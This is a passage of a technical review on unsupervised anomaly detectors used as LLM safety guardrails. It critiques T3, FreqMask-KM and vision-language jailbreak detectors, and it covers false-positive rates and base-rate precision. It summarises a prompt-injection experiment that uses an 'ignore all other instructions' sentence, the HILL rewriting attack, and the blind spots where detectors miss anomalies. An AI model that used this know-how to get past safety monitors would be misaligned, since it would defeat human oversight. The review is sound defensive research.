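The methods disagree about both new prompts. The neighbour-based methods flag the prompt at (6, 2), but the Mahalanobis distance misses it because the single ellipsoid covers the empty space between the groups. The prompt at (10, 4) is closer to a benign prompt than the benign prompts are to one another, so the neighbour-based methods pass it. But it has the largest Mahalanobis distance in the table because benign prompts vary so little in the vertical direction.

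A Gaussian mixture with one ellipsoid per group would catch (6, 2), because its Mahalanobis distance from either centre is 9.2, compared with 1.41 for every benign prompt. This works only because the number of components, K = 2, happens to match the number of groups.

The nearest-neighbour result depends on the units. If we divide the horizontal coordinate by 10, the new prompt at (6, 2) is 1.08 from its nearest benign prompt. The benign prompts are 0.8 to 1.0 from theirs, so the new prompt barely stands out. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change, because the covariance matrix Σ rescales with the data.

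### Cuts, boundaries and reconstructions

The isolation forest, which dates from 2008, separates points with random cuts instead of measuring density or distance. It relies on anomalies being few and different, so that they take fewer cuts to isolate. *RIFT* (2026) describes the procedure. Each tree starts from a random sample of the reference set. The program picks a random coordinate and a random value between the sample's lowest and highest values on that coordinate, then splits the sample there. It splits each part the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. To score a new prompt, the program follows it down each tree and counts the cuts.

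Suppose a sample contains nine prompts of between 10 and 100 tokens and one of 1,000 tokens. A random cut on length has a 91% chance (900/990) of falling between 100 and 1,000, so a single cut usually isolates the long prompt, while isolating any of the others usually takes several cuts.

If h(x) is the average number of cuts over all trees and n is the number of prompts in each sample, the score is

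s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n)), where c(n) = 2[ln(n − 1) + 0.5772] − 2(n − 1)/n.

The constant c(n) is roughly the number of cuts an ordinary point needs. For samples of 256 prompts, it is about 10.2. A prompt that takes 10.2 cuts therefore scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 scores 0.71. According to *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), a score close to 1 suggests an anomaly, and a score well below 0.5 suggests an ordinary point. The method is fast because it computes no distances, and 100 trees are usually enough to keep the scores stable.

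Each cut in an isolation forest uses only one coordinate, so the forest can easily miss a prompt that is unusual only in its combination of values (*Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, 2024). Embeddings make this worse because they have so many coordinates. Tree depth is commonly limited to the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, which is eight cuts for 256 prompts. If a prompt is unusual in just one of 768 coordinates, the chance that at least one of eight cuts uses that coordinate is about 1%. An isolation forest is therefore probably better suited to a handful of informative statistics than to a raw embedding.

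A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the reference set and doesn't try to describe what is inside. One version looks for the smallest ball, with centre c and radius R, that contains nearly all the points:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here n is the number of reference prompts and ξᵢ measures how far the i-th one lies outside the ball. The function φ first maps the prompts into another space, chosen so that a ball there can correspond to a curved or even divided region in the original space. The setting ν is an upper limit on the share of reference prompts left outside the ball, so it roughly fixes the false-positive rate in advance. The assumption is that most normal data lies in a fairly compact region and that anomalies may occur anywhere else.

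The review applies this type of detector to the records of 3,772 patients, 93 of whom had a thyroid disorder. The best version reached an AUROC of only 0.839 on the validation data, which the review takes as a sign that a step is missing. The six measurements had not been put on a common scale, so those with the widest ranges dominated the distances. Like Fang and colleagues, the review relied on a few labels to choose the settings, including labels for nine anomalies in the thyroid data.

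An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. The operator trains it on benign data and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score:

s(x) = ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖².

The assumption is that normal data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. A network that has learned this surface should therefore restore normal inputs well and anomalies badly.

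Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that the second half of this can fail. Their proof starts from principal component analysis, which finds the flat surface that best fits the data and reconstructs each point as the nearest point on that surface. The surface extends forever, and every point on it has zero error. In the worked example, the best line through the six benign prompts is horizontal, at height 2. The prompt at (6, 2) and one at (1,000, 2), far from everything in the reference set, are both on that line and have zero error, while four of the six benign prompts have an error of 1.

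An autoencoder without non-linear layers learns the same surface, so the proof also applies to it. For non-linear networks, Bouman and Heskes prove the failure only for a simple dataset. But in their experiments on artificial data and real images, such networks also restored anomalies almost perfectly, both beyond the normal data and in the gaps between groups. They warn that an attacker could target these regions. Also measuring distance within the compressed representation may help, but their experiments suggest that this isn't always reliable either.

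### Setting the threshold

To interpret an anomaly score, an operator needs to know how benign prompts score. Operators usually set aside some benign prompts before fitting the detector, score them afterwards and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. These prompts must be kept out of the fitting because a detector tends to give its own reference prompts low scores. With nearest-neighbour distance, for example, each reference prompt is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

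If the operator holds out n benign prompts and uses the k-th highest score as the threshold, a new benign prompt from the same distribution exceeds it with probability k/(n + 1), provided there are no ties. With 9,999 held-out prompts and k = 100, this is 1%. That figure is an average over possible held-out sets, and the true rate for any particular set will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 200 held-out prompts, the lowest rate the operator can set this way is 1/201, or about 0.5%, which is ten times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged.

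An acceptable average false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for some users. Suppose 5% of benign prompts are in a language that is rare in the reference set. If the detector flags 12% of those prompts and 0.4% of the rest, the overall rate is still about 1%. The operator can set a separate threshold for each language or product, but each threshold needs its own held-out set. If benign traffic changes after a threshold is set, the calculation behind it is out of date.

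Some operators don't need to fix a rate. The review contrasts a bank whose fraud analysts can investigate only a fixed number of alarms a day with a card company that freezes cards automatically. The bank can send its analysts the highest-scoring cases each day, but the company needs to limit how many honest customers it inconveniences.

### Why low density is not enough

There are good reasons to think that even the exact probability density of normal data would not determine which prompts are anomalies. The review defines anomalies as data with a low density, which would make all these detectors approximations to an ideal one that uses the exact density.

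Density can be a misleading anomaly score in high-dimensional spaces. In a standard Gaussian with d independent dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all points lie at a distance of about √d from it. For d = 768, this distance is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The density at the centre is around 10¹⁶⁷ times the density at that distance, yet a prompt at the centre would be unlike any in the reference set. One remedy is a typicality test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

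Distances between points also become nearly equal. Two random points from this Gaussian are about 39 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1, whereas in two dimensions the average distance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9. A point's nearest neighbour is therefore not much nearer than any other point. The effect is weaker in real embeddings, because their coordinates are correlated and the data vary in far fewer directions than the embedding has coordinates.

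Deep density models have failed more surprisingly, by assigning higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.389, and the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, one per dimension, so the difference averaged about 3,300 bits per image. The same reversal occurred with two other types of model and several other pairs of collections, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

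Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result partly by the lower variance of the foreign images, which can therefore fall within the high-density region. Perplexity filters have a similar problem with text, since they tend to pass fluent jailbreaks and flag benign code.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not solve this, because density depends on how the data are written down. Suppose that 10% of prompts have between 5 and 15 tokens and another 10% have between 500 and 1,500. Per token of length, the density is 1% in the short range and 0.01% in the long one, so the long prompts look a hundred times less normal. If length is measured on a logarithmic scale instead, the same prompts have equal density in both ranges, because the ranges are equally wide: each runs from some length to three times that length.

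In general, if an invertible function f re-expresses the data, the density at each point becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. A function that stretches every region equally leaves the ranking of densities unchanged, but most functions don't. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the points one could want, some invertible re-expression makes the densities follow it. It can turn the most normal point into the least normal one without losing any information, and the typicality test is vulnerable to the same trick.

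Density-based detectors may still work despite this result. The functions in the proof can be quite artificial, and developers train embeddings so that distance follows meaning, which makes some representations much more sensible than others. The theorem also applies to continuous data such as embeddings and not directly to text, although Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices, such as how to divide text into tokens, can similarly change its probability. But even with more data, an operator still has to decide what kind of unusualness matters, and makes much of that decision by choosing a representation.

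Le Lan and Dinh suggest making the decision explicit by comparing two densities instead of using one. If b(x) is the density of benign prompts and g(x) is the density of a chosen background, the ratio b(x)/g(x) is the same in every representation because the stretching factor cancels. Scott and Blanchard's comparison of a clean set with unlabelled traffic has this property. But the operator must choose the background, which amounts to guessing where anomalies occur. Plain density scoring also involves such a guess, since it is equivalent to assuming a uniform background.

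### An early test on prompt injection

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) used these generic detectors to look for prompt injections, an early application of them to language models. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a simple transformation that turns the model's intermediate activations into a prediction of the next token, showing how the prediction develops from layer to layer.

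The researchers gave the model Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks. For half of the comparison, they added a sentence telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They represented each prompt by the log probability of every possible answer at every layer. They then fitted an isolation forest and a local outlier factor detector to normal prompts only, using scikit-learn's default settings.

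On five tasks, both detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.98. On the other four, the isolation forest scored between 0.59 and 0.74 and the local outlier factor between 0.64 and 0.81. Detection worked best where the attack reduced the model's accuracy most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the injection cut accuracy from 67% to zero, and the local outlier factor perfectly separated prompts with the injection from those without it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 62.6%, and the same detector had an AUROC of only 0.64. One would expect this because the representation consists of the model's predictions, so an injection that doesn't change them leaves little to detect.

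A variant of the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the activations of one middle layer, did as well as or better than the more elaborate representation on eight of the nine tasks. The added complexity was therefore not clearly justified, although Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two would work better than either alone.

The conditions also favoured the detectors, because each had to learn only one task's prompts and the attack always used the same sentence apart from the wrong answer. Belrose and colleagues compared the injected prompts only with normal ones, so the results don't show whether an odd but harmless sentence in the same place would also have set off the detectors.

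## How well detectors trained on safe prompts perform

In Belrose and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment, each detector had to learn the prompts of a single multiple-choice task. An operator's traffic is far more varied, and two studies from 2026 use data closer to it. Ganguly and colleagues fit a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts on many subjects and test it on 18 benchmarks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, from ETH Zürich, fits detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models. Both get good results on some tests, but how much those results mean depends largely on which harmless prompts the detectors had to distinguish from harmful ones.

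### Twelve numbers for each prompt

Ganguly and colleagues call their detector T3, after *Trust The Typical*. Instead of fitting a density to the embeddings, it measures how each new prompt sits among its neighbours. It uses embeddings from three public models, each scaled to length 1. In each of the three spaces, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. It then computes four measures for each new prompt:

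1. whether it lies inside any reference prompt's ball;
2. how many reference prompts' balls it lies inside, divided by k times the size of the reference set;
3. what share of the reference prompts lie inside its own ball;
4. whether any reference prompt lies inside its own ball.

The paper calls its four measures precision, density, recall and coverage, although this "precision" is unrelated to the usual one. Computing them in three spaces gives twelve numbers per prompt. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns what these numbers look like for safe prompts, and a new prompt scores highly if its numbers are unusual. The fit needs little data, since the AUROC was already about 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts.

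### Strong on hate speech, weaker on harmful requests

The table shows the AUROC for nine of the collections. The last column shows the best result among the trained safety classifiers and commercial moderation services in the same comparison.

| Collection | Harmful text | T3 with one-class SVM | T3 with mixture | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Online posts | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.921 |
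| Davidson | Online posts | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.979 |
| CivilComments | Online posts | 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| AdvBench | Requests | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.891 |
| JailbreakBench | Requests | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.837 |
| HarmBench | Requests | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Requests | 0.759 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| BeaverTails | Requests | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | Requests | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.842 |

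On offensive posts, T3 matched or beat every classifier without training on any hate speech. The trained classifiers were clearly better on the last four collections of harmful requests, which are closer to what a chatbot's operator needs to find. With the SVM, T3 did little better than chance on BeaverTails and XSTest. Whether the mixture or the SVM did better depended on the collection, and an operator without labelled harmful prompts could not tell which to choose.

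Ganguly and colleagues put most weight on a different measure, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. On OffensEval, T3's rate was 2.0%, which they describe as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, a classifier called DuoGuard, at 75.2%. However, Google's Perspective API, a commercial service in the same table, had the lowest competing rate, 51.7%, and the reduction over that is about 26-fold. Some other competitors look worse than they are. For Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, the researchers converted verdicts into a few fixed scores, which gave it a false-positive rate of 100% on every collection of posts. When they used the model's own probabilities instead, its rate on OffensEval fell to 70%.

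The figures reported as false-positive rates in this column are almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it flags 5% of benign ones, with the roles of the two classes swapped. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and every AdvBench figure in the column, for T3 and its competitors alike, is a whole number of 520ths (T3's 17.31% is 90/520). A false-positive rate would be a share of the 15,000 benign test prompts, and such shares would rarely all be whole numbers of 520ths. If this reading is right, T3 with the SVM catches 83% of AdvBench prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 42% of HarmBench prompts and 12% of those from BeaverTails and XSTest.

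The swap matters most for the results on over-refusal, the habit of rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench, which contains such requests and 600 toxic prompts for comparison, the paper reports a false-positive rate for T3 of 22.2% with the mixture and 25.2% with the SVM, against 14.8% for Llama Guard and 43.5% for DuoGuard. These figures all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 600, so they too seem to be shares of toxic prompts missed. If so, T3 missed about a quarter of the toxic prompts while flagging 5% of the harmless ones, which is a respectable result but doesn't measure over-refusal.

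T3 also had an advantage in this test. For the other benchmarks of harmful requests, the researchers fitted it to general instructions, but here they fitted it to 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and tested it on another 1,500. An operator who has collected thousands of alarming but harmless requests could do the same. The AUROC of 0.934 doesn't measure how T3 would treat such requests if it had been fitted only to ordinary ones.

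### Harm or source?

In most of these tests, the harmless and harmful texts come from different sources. The harmless texts are instructions that people wrote for language models, while the harmful texts in the hate-speech tests are largely posts and comments from social media and news sites. A detector that learned only to tell instructions from tweets would do very well, but it would also flag harmless tweets. Most of the hate-speech datasets also contain inoffensive posts, so scoring those would have been a simple way to check for this problem.

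The paper shows how easily such detectors separate sources. When the researchers used mathematics problems as the safe set and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the anomalies, nearly every method had an almost perfect AUROC, including generic ones that had failed elsewhere. They rightly present this as a success at keeping a model on its assigned subject. But the cooking texts were harmless, so the result also means that a detector fitted to one kind of benign traffic can flag nearly all of another.

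In the tests on specialised subjects, T3 had an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts that violated human-resources policies and 0.995 on prompts that violated policies about code. The benign test prompts were again general instructions, so a detector of human-resources language or of code could have scored just as well. The results are therefore weak evidence for Ganguly and colleagues' conclusion that harmful content leaves a consistent geometric signature whatever its subject.

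The safe set for the multilingual tests was 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. The harmful prompts came from RTP-LX and XSafety, with up to 800 per language. The paper lists no separate set of harmless prompts for each language. The full OpenAssistant collection covers many languages, but the paper describes the detector as trained only on English. If so, all or nearly all of the Hindi and Japanese test prompts were harmful, and flagging every Hindi prompt would have counted as perfect detection.

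On RTP-LX, the SVM version had an AUROC of 0.980 in English, 0.979 in Hindi and 0.982 in Japanese, so language alone can't explain the results. If foreign languages were setting off the detector, English should have been noticeably harder. The cause must be something the texts share across languages. It may be toxicity, as the researchers believe, or it may be the form of the texts, since RTP-LX is adapted from a collection of sentence fragments for a model to complete, which look little like instructions. In either case, the test gives no false-positive rate for harmless questions in Hindi, which an operator would need to know before relying on the detector in that language.

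Ganguly and colleagues discuss two tests that bear on this objection. The first used hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two responses. They treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, so both classes had the same source, and every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because the chosen responses contain plenty of profanity and often differ from the rejected ones by a few words. That is a fair reply, since a rejected response need not be harmful at all. (Awkwardly, an appendix lists hh-rlhf as the source of a quarter of T3's reference prompts, while the main text names only the other three sources.)

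The second test used HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's innocent-looking questions. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on these prompts, and the researchers conclude that it works as long as the reference set represents safe use properly. This is better evidence because the prompts were meant to look benign. But they all came from one attack and may share its phrasing, as AdvBench prompts do. Scoring real students' questions rewritten in the same way would show whether T3 detects the harmful content or just HILL's phrasing.

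The researchers also argue that every safety method depends on its training data, and that supervised classifiers too fail when inputs differ from their training data. They recommend combining T3 with a model that can reason about intent in borderline cases.

### A lone harmful prompt

Two of T3's four measures depend on the other prompts in the batch, because the size of the ball around a new prompt depends on how close those prompts are. In a benchmark, the batch contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts. An AdvBench prompt's nearest neighbours in the batch are other AdvBench prompts, so its ball is small and contains few or no reference prompts. This is a strong sign of an anomaly, but it reflects a cluster of prompts unlike the reference set, and a rare harmful prompt in live traffic would not be part of such a cluster.

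Suppose instead that k = 1 and one harmful prompt arrives with nine ordinary ones, which come from the same distribution as the reference set. A given reference prompt lies inside the harmful prompt's ball only if it is closer to the harmful prompt than all nine ordinary prompts are. Since these ten prompts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the closest, so the probability is 1/10. This probability doesn't depend on where the harmful prompt lies, so it is the same for a request for a bomb as for a request for a cake. The same argument applies to any k and any batch size.

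Ganguly and colleagues use this argument to prove that the third measure averages k/n for safe prompts, where n is the number of new prompts. But their proof assumes only that the other prompts are safe, so it also applies when the prompt being scored is harmful. The third and fourth measures therefore provide no information for detecting a lone harmful prompt in ordinary traffic.

The paper's ablation, which tests the detector with parts removed, shows how much this could matter. On four test sets, including OffensEval and RealToxicityPrompts, the paper's error column lists 0.1% to 1.6% for T3 with all four measures, and 21% to 35% with only the first two, which ignore the rest of the batch. If the column again gives the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% false-positive rate, T3 with only those two measures would catch 65% to 79% of harmful prompts instead of nearly all. The researchers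 take this as evidence that all four measures are needed. For an operator looking for rare prompts, the two-measure figures are probably more realistic, though they come from test sets on which T3 does especially well.

The loss could be larger on AdvBench. The researchers also tested a detector that scores each prompt separately by its distance to the nearest reference prompts, using one of T3's three embedding models. Its AUROC on AdvBench was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful prompts as more normal than safe ones. The similarity of AdvBench prompts to one another may well explain much of T3's AUROC of 0.96.

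Batch dependence could help detect a coordinated campaign, such as thousands of messages from one set of instructions, but a harmless new product template would also trigger the detector. An operator would also have to refit T3 for the batch size in use, because with k = 5 the third measure averages about 0.03% for safe prompts in a batch of 15,000 but about 16% in a batch of 32, the size used when T3 ran inside vLLM.

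### Local sparsity, step by step

The ETH Zürich researchers use activations instead of embeddings. An activation in an eight-billion-parameter model may consist of 4,096 numbers, and distance-based detectors tend to do badly with so many. The researchers propose that only a few features matter for any one kind of text. They base this on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations and each text involves only a few concepts. Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, takes four steps.

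1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from safe examples. Instead of compressing an activation a, it expands it into 16,384 features z, most of which are zero for any given text. The encoder computes z = max(0, Wa + b), and training minimises

 ‖a − decode(z)‖² + λ Σ |z_j|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature. For the larger models, around 100 features are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

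2. Divide the safe examples into clusters with similar features. The number of clusters is between 50 and 200, depending on the model. Each has a centre μ, the average of its members.

3. Choose a mask M, the set of features that are active most often across all the safe examples, and ignore the rest. The mask keeps 400 features for LLaMA3-8B and only 25 for Gemma 4 26B.

4. Assign a new example to the cluster with the nearest centre and add up the differences on the features in the mask:

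 s(x) = Σ |z_j − μ_j|, for j in M.

If the mask kept three features and the centre were (2, 0, 1), a new example at (0.5, 3, 1) would score 1.5 + 3 + 0 = 4.5. A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, instead learns a separate mask for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score. For most models, it also makes small adjustments to the autoencoder for each cluster.

The detector is an output guardrail. It uses the activation at the last token of the model's response, so it can't score anything until the model has finished answering. The reference set of safe examples includes the model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, so a harmful prompt counts as safe if the model refuses it. The detector therefore looks for unsafe exchanges, which are useful to detect but differ from harmful prompts.

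The test is better designed than those for T3 in one respect, because its safe examples include the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and its unsafe examples come from the same two collections. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. A detector would gain less by only recognising BeaverTails text. But the test pools these examples with mathematics problems, code and general instructions, so differences between sources could still account for part of the result.

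### Half as many caught as with labels

The next table compares the two detectors with the Mahalanobis distance and with a supervised probe, a linear classifier trained with labels on the same sparse features. Each figure is an average over three kinds of unsafe example: BeaverTails, ToxiGen and HarmBench attacks. The last four columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Model | AUROC, FreqMask-KM | AUROC, probe | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Probe |
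|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.982 | 28.7% | 35.9% | 26.4% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 45.0% | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 45.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 94.2% |

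On LLaMA3, at a false-positive rate of 5%, FreqMask-KM catches 45.7% of unsafe examples without using labels, while the probe catches 90.5%. The AUROC of FreqMask-KM is only 0.035 lower than the probe's. AUROC can miss a large difference at strict thresholds because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many harmless exchanges for any operator to use.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because its labels came from the same three kinds of unsafe example as the test. The researchers treat the probe as an upper bound on performance rather than a competing method. The main argument for a one-class detector is that it might catch attacks that nobody has labelled yet. To test that, one could train the probe without HarmBench attacks and compare how many of them each method catches.

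The results also give only moderate support to the theory behind the method. The researchers show that the data have few effective dimensions locally. In a typical LLaMA3 cluster, 22 directions account for 90% of the variation among its most active features, against 72 directions for all features across the whole set. But detectors that ignore this structure do nearly as well. Averaged over the five larger models, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.904 and LearnedMask-LoRA 0.909, compared with 0.903 for an ordinary Gaussian mixture on the raw activations and 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance. Masking raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. A version with a separate frequency mask for each cluster, which would seem the most natural use of local sparsity, averaged only 0.790.

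The researchers, like Fang and colleagues, used labelled examples to choose settings such as the number of clusters and the mask size, so an operator without labels might get lower figures.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

In the tests so far, the harmless examples came from the same sources as the reference set. Live traffic also contains harmless prompts of kinds the reference set lacks, which is called benign shift. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* measures the effect of this shift by adding two harmless collections the detector had not seen. One is HellaSwag, which has 10,042 exercises in completing descriptions of everyday situations. The other is 43,835 examples from the "helpful" part of hh-rlhf, in which people ask an assistant for ordinary help. The threshold stayed at the level that flagged 5% of the familiar safe examples.

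| Model | AUROC before calibration | AUROC after | New benign examples flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

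Before calibration, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless examples. On three of the six models, the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The new examples were requests for everyday help, which make up most of what a general chatbot receives. The detector treated them as anomalies because its reference set leaned towards mathematics, code, examination questions and safety benchmarks. An operator who fitted it to real traffic would avoid this mistake, but would have the same problem whenever the traffic changed.

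Part of the problem is that a score that is normal in one cluster can be unusually high in another. On LLaMA3, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and more than half in seven others.

The remedy was to rescale the score in each cluster:

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c,

where a_c and b_c are constants for cluster c. Logistic regression finds them from labelled examples, and a penalty pulls each pair towards the values for the pooled data, so that a cluster with few labels doesn't get extreme constants. Rescaling all scores in the same way would leave their order unchanged and achieve nothing. Different constants can move every example in one cluster above every example in another.

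This works because unsafe examples and new benign examples tend to fall in different clusters. On every model, half of the unsafe examples fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the new benign examples fell in one to three other clusters. The calibration can therefore lower the scores in the clusters that contain most of the new benign examples without affecting most of the unsafe ones. It can also make a_c negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where unsafe examples lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

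The labeled data consisted of 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the new benign data and half of the familiar safe examples. With these labels, the AUROC of the two detectors rose to between 0.962 and 0.990, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for the supervised probe. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the calibrated FreqMask-KM caught between 68% and 98% of unsafe examples.

### Is the calibrated detector still unsupervised?

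This method would be more fairly described as "semi-supervised", in the sense of learning from mostly safe data with some labelled anomalies. The autoencoder, clusters and mask come from safe examples alone, but the final score comes from a classifier that has learned from labelled unsafe examples. The constant b_c largely reflects how often examples in cluster c turned out to be unsafe. The study had about 314,000 unsafe examples, so 1% is roughly 3,140 labels, which is more than many operators have and enough to train an ordinary classifier.

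FreqMask-KM seems to use labels efficiently. With only about ten labelled unsafe examples and a similar number of new benign ones, its AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892. An operator with a handful of confirmed cases could probably supply that many examples, but would find it hard to train a reliable classifier on so few.

However, the labelled benign examples came from the same two collections as the test. The result shows that an operator can correct for a benign shift after noticing it and labelling some of it, but not that the detector can handle the next shift. Calibration may also sacrifice some of the uncalibrated detector's advantage, which was that its scores didn't depend on assumptions about which kinds of anomaly were harmful. If a cluster has contained only harmless examples so far, its constant will be low, and a new kind of attack that lands there will receive a low score.

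The researchers warn that an operator who uses their method alone may respond to false alarms by raising the threshold. This would let more unsafe material through and could leave the operator worse off than with a well-calibrated supervised classifier. The researchers say they do not advocate replacing supervised systems with unsupervised ones.

### Contrary evidence from models that read images

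*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports no such rise in scores. Its detector, built for models that take images as well as text, gave consistently low anomaly scores to complex harmless prompts that differed from its training prompts. The detector reads the activation at the last token of the input, so it can act before the model answers. Its average AUROC across six kinds of jailbreak was between 0.971 and 0.984 on the three models tested.

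The main test already included some benign shift, because the safe training examples came from GQA, a collection of questions about images, while the safe test examples came from MM-Vet v2, a broader test of what vision-language models can do. The detector still separated the safe test examples from attacks very well, and better than FreqMask-KM did before calibration.

The likely explanation is that this detector is only partly one-class. Before looking for anomalies, it passes the activation at each layer through a linear classifier that estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. Liang and colleagues train these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and harmful inputs, with the harmful text taken from AdvBench. An autoencoder then learns the usual pattern of probabilities across layers from 320 safe inputs, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. An unfamiliar subject can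 change an activation a great deal without changing these probabilities much, because most features unrelated to harm have little effect on the classifiers' output. Replacing the probabilities with raw activations reduced performance more than any other variation the researchers tested. The detector was trained without jailbreaks, so it does generalise to attacks it hasn't seen, but it needed labelled harmful requests to do so.

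In *SelfGuard*, a later study of similar models, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a substantial false-positive rate. They trained a detector on harmless image-text pairs and on artificial "harmful" versions made by mismatching the image and text, inserting forbidden concepts or adding manipulative templates. They then took harmless questions from MM-Vet, the predecessor of the collection that Liang and colleagues used, and made them less typical by adding template phrases, extra length or several reasoning steps. The detector caught 99.1% of jailbreaks but flagged 20.2% of these harmless questions. JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learns from benign data, flagged 34.9%.

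Jing and colleagues did not test the detector of Liang and colleagues on these questions, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. They tested two versions of VLGuard, a model trained on labelled harmful examples, which flagged 39% to 40% of the questions. Benign shift is evidently a problem for supervised guardrails too, and in this test it was a worse problem for them.

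## Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

A detector with a 5% false-positive rate usually looks good on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful. But nearly all prompts in live traffic are harmless, so the 5% it wrongly flags can far outnumber the harmful prompts it catches. Security researchers ran into this problem long before chatbots existed. Statisticians have since found ways to limit the share of alarms that are false, but when harm is rare, those methods often meet that limit by flagging nothing.

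### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N prompts, πN are harmful and the detector flags tπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is therefore

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use in terms of odds. Dividing true alarms by false ones gives

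precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] · [t / f].

A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by the detector's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. FreqMask-KM on LLaMA3 caught 45.7% of unsafe examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, so its flag multiplies the odds by 9.14. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they rise only to about 1 to 109, which means about 109 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught.

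The table applies the formula to one million prompts a day.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 45.7% | 457 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% (assumed) | 200 | 999 | 16.7% |
| 20% | 5% | 45.7% | 91,400 | 40,000 | 69.6% |

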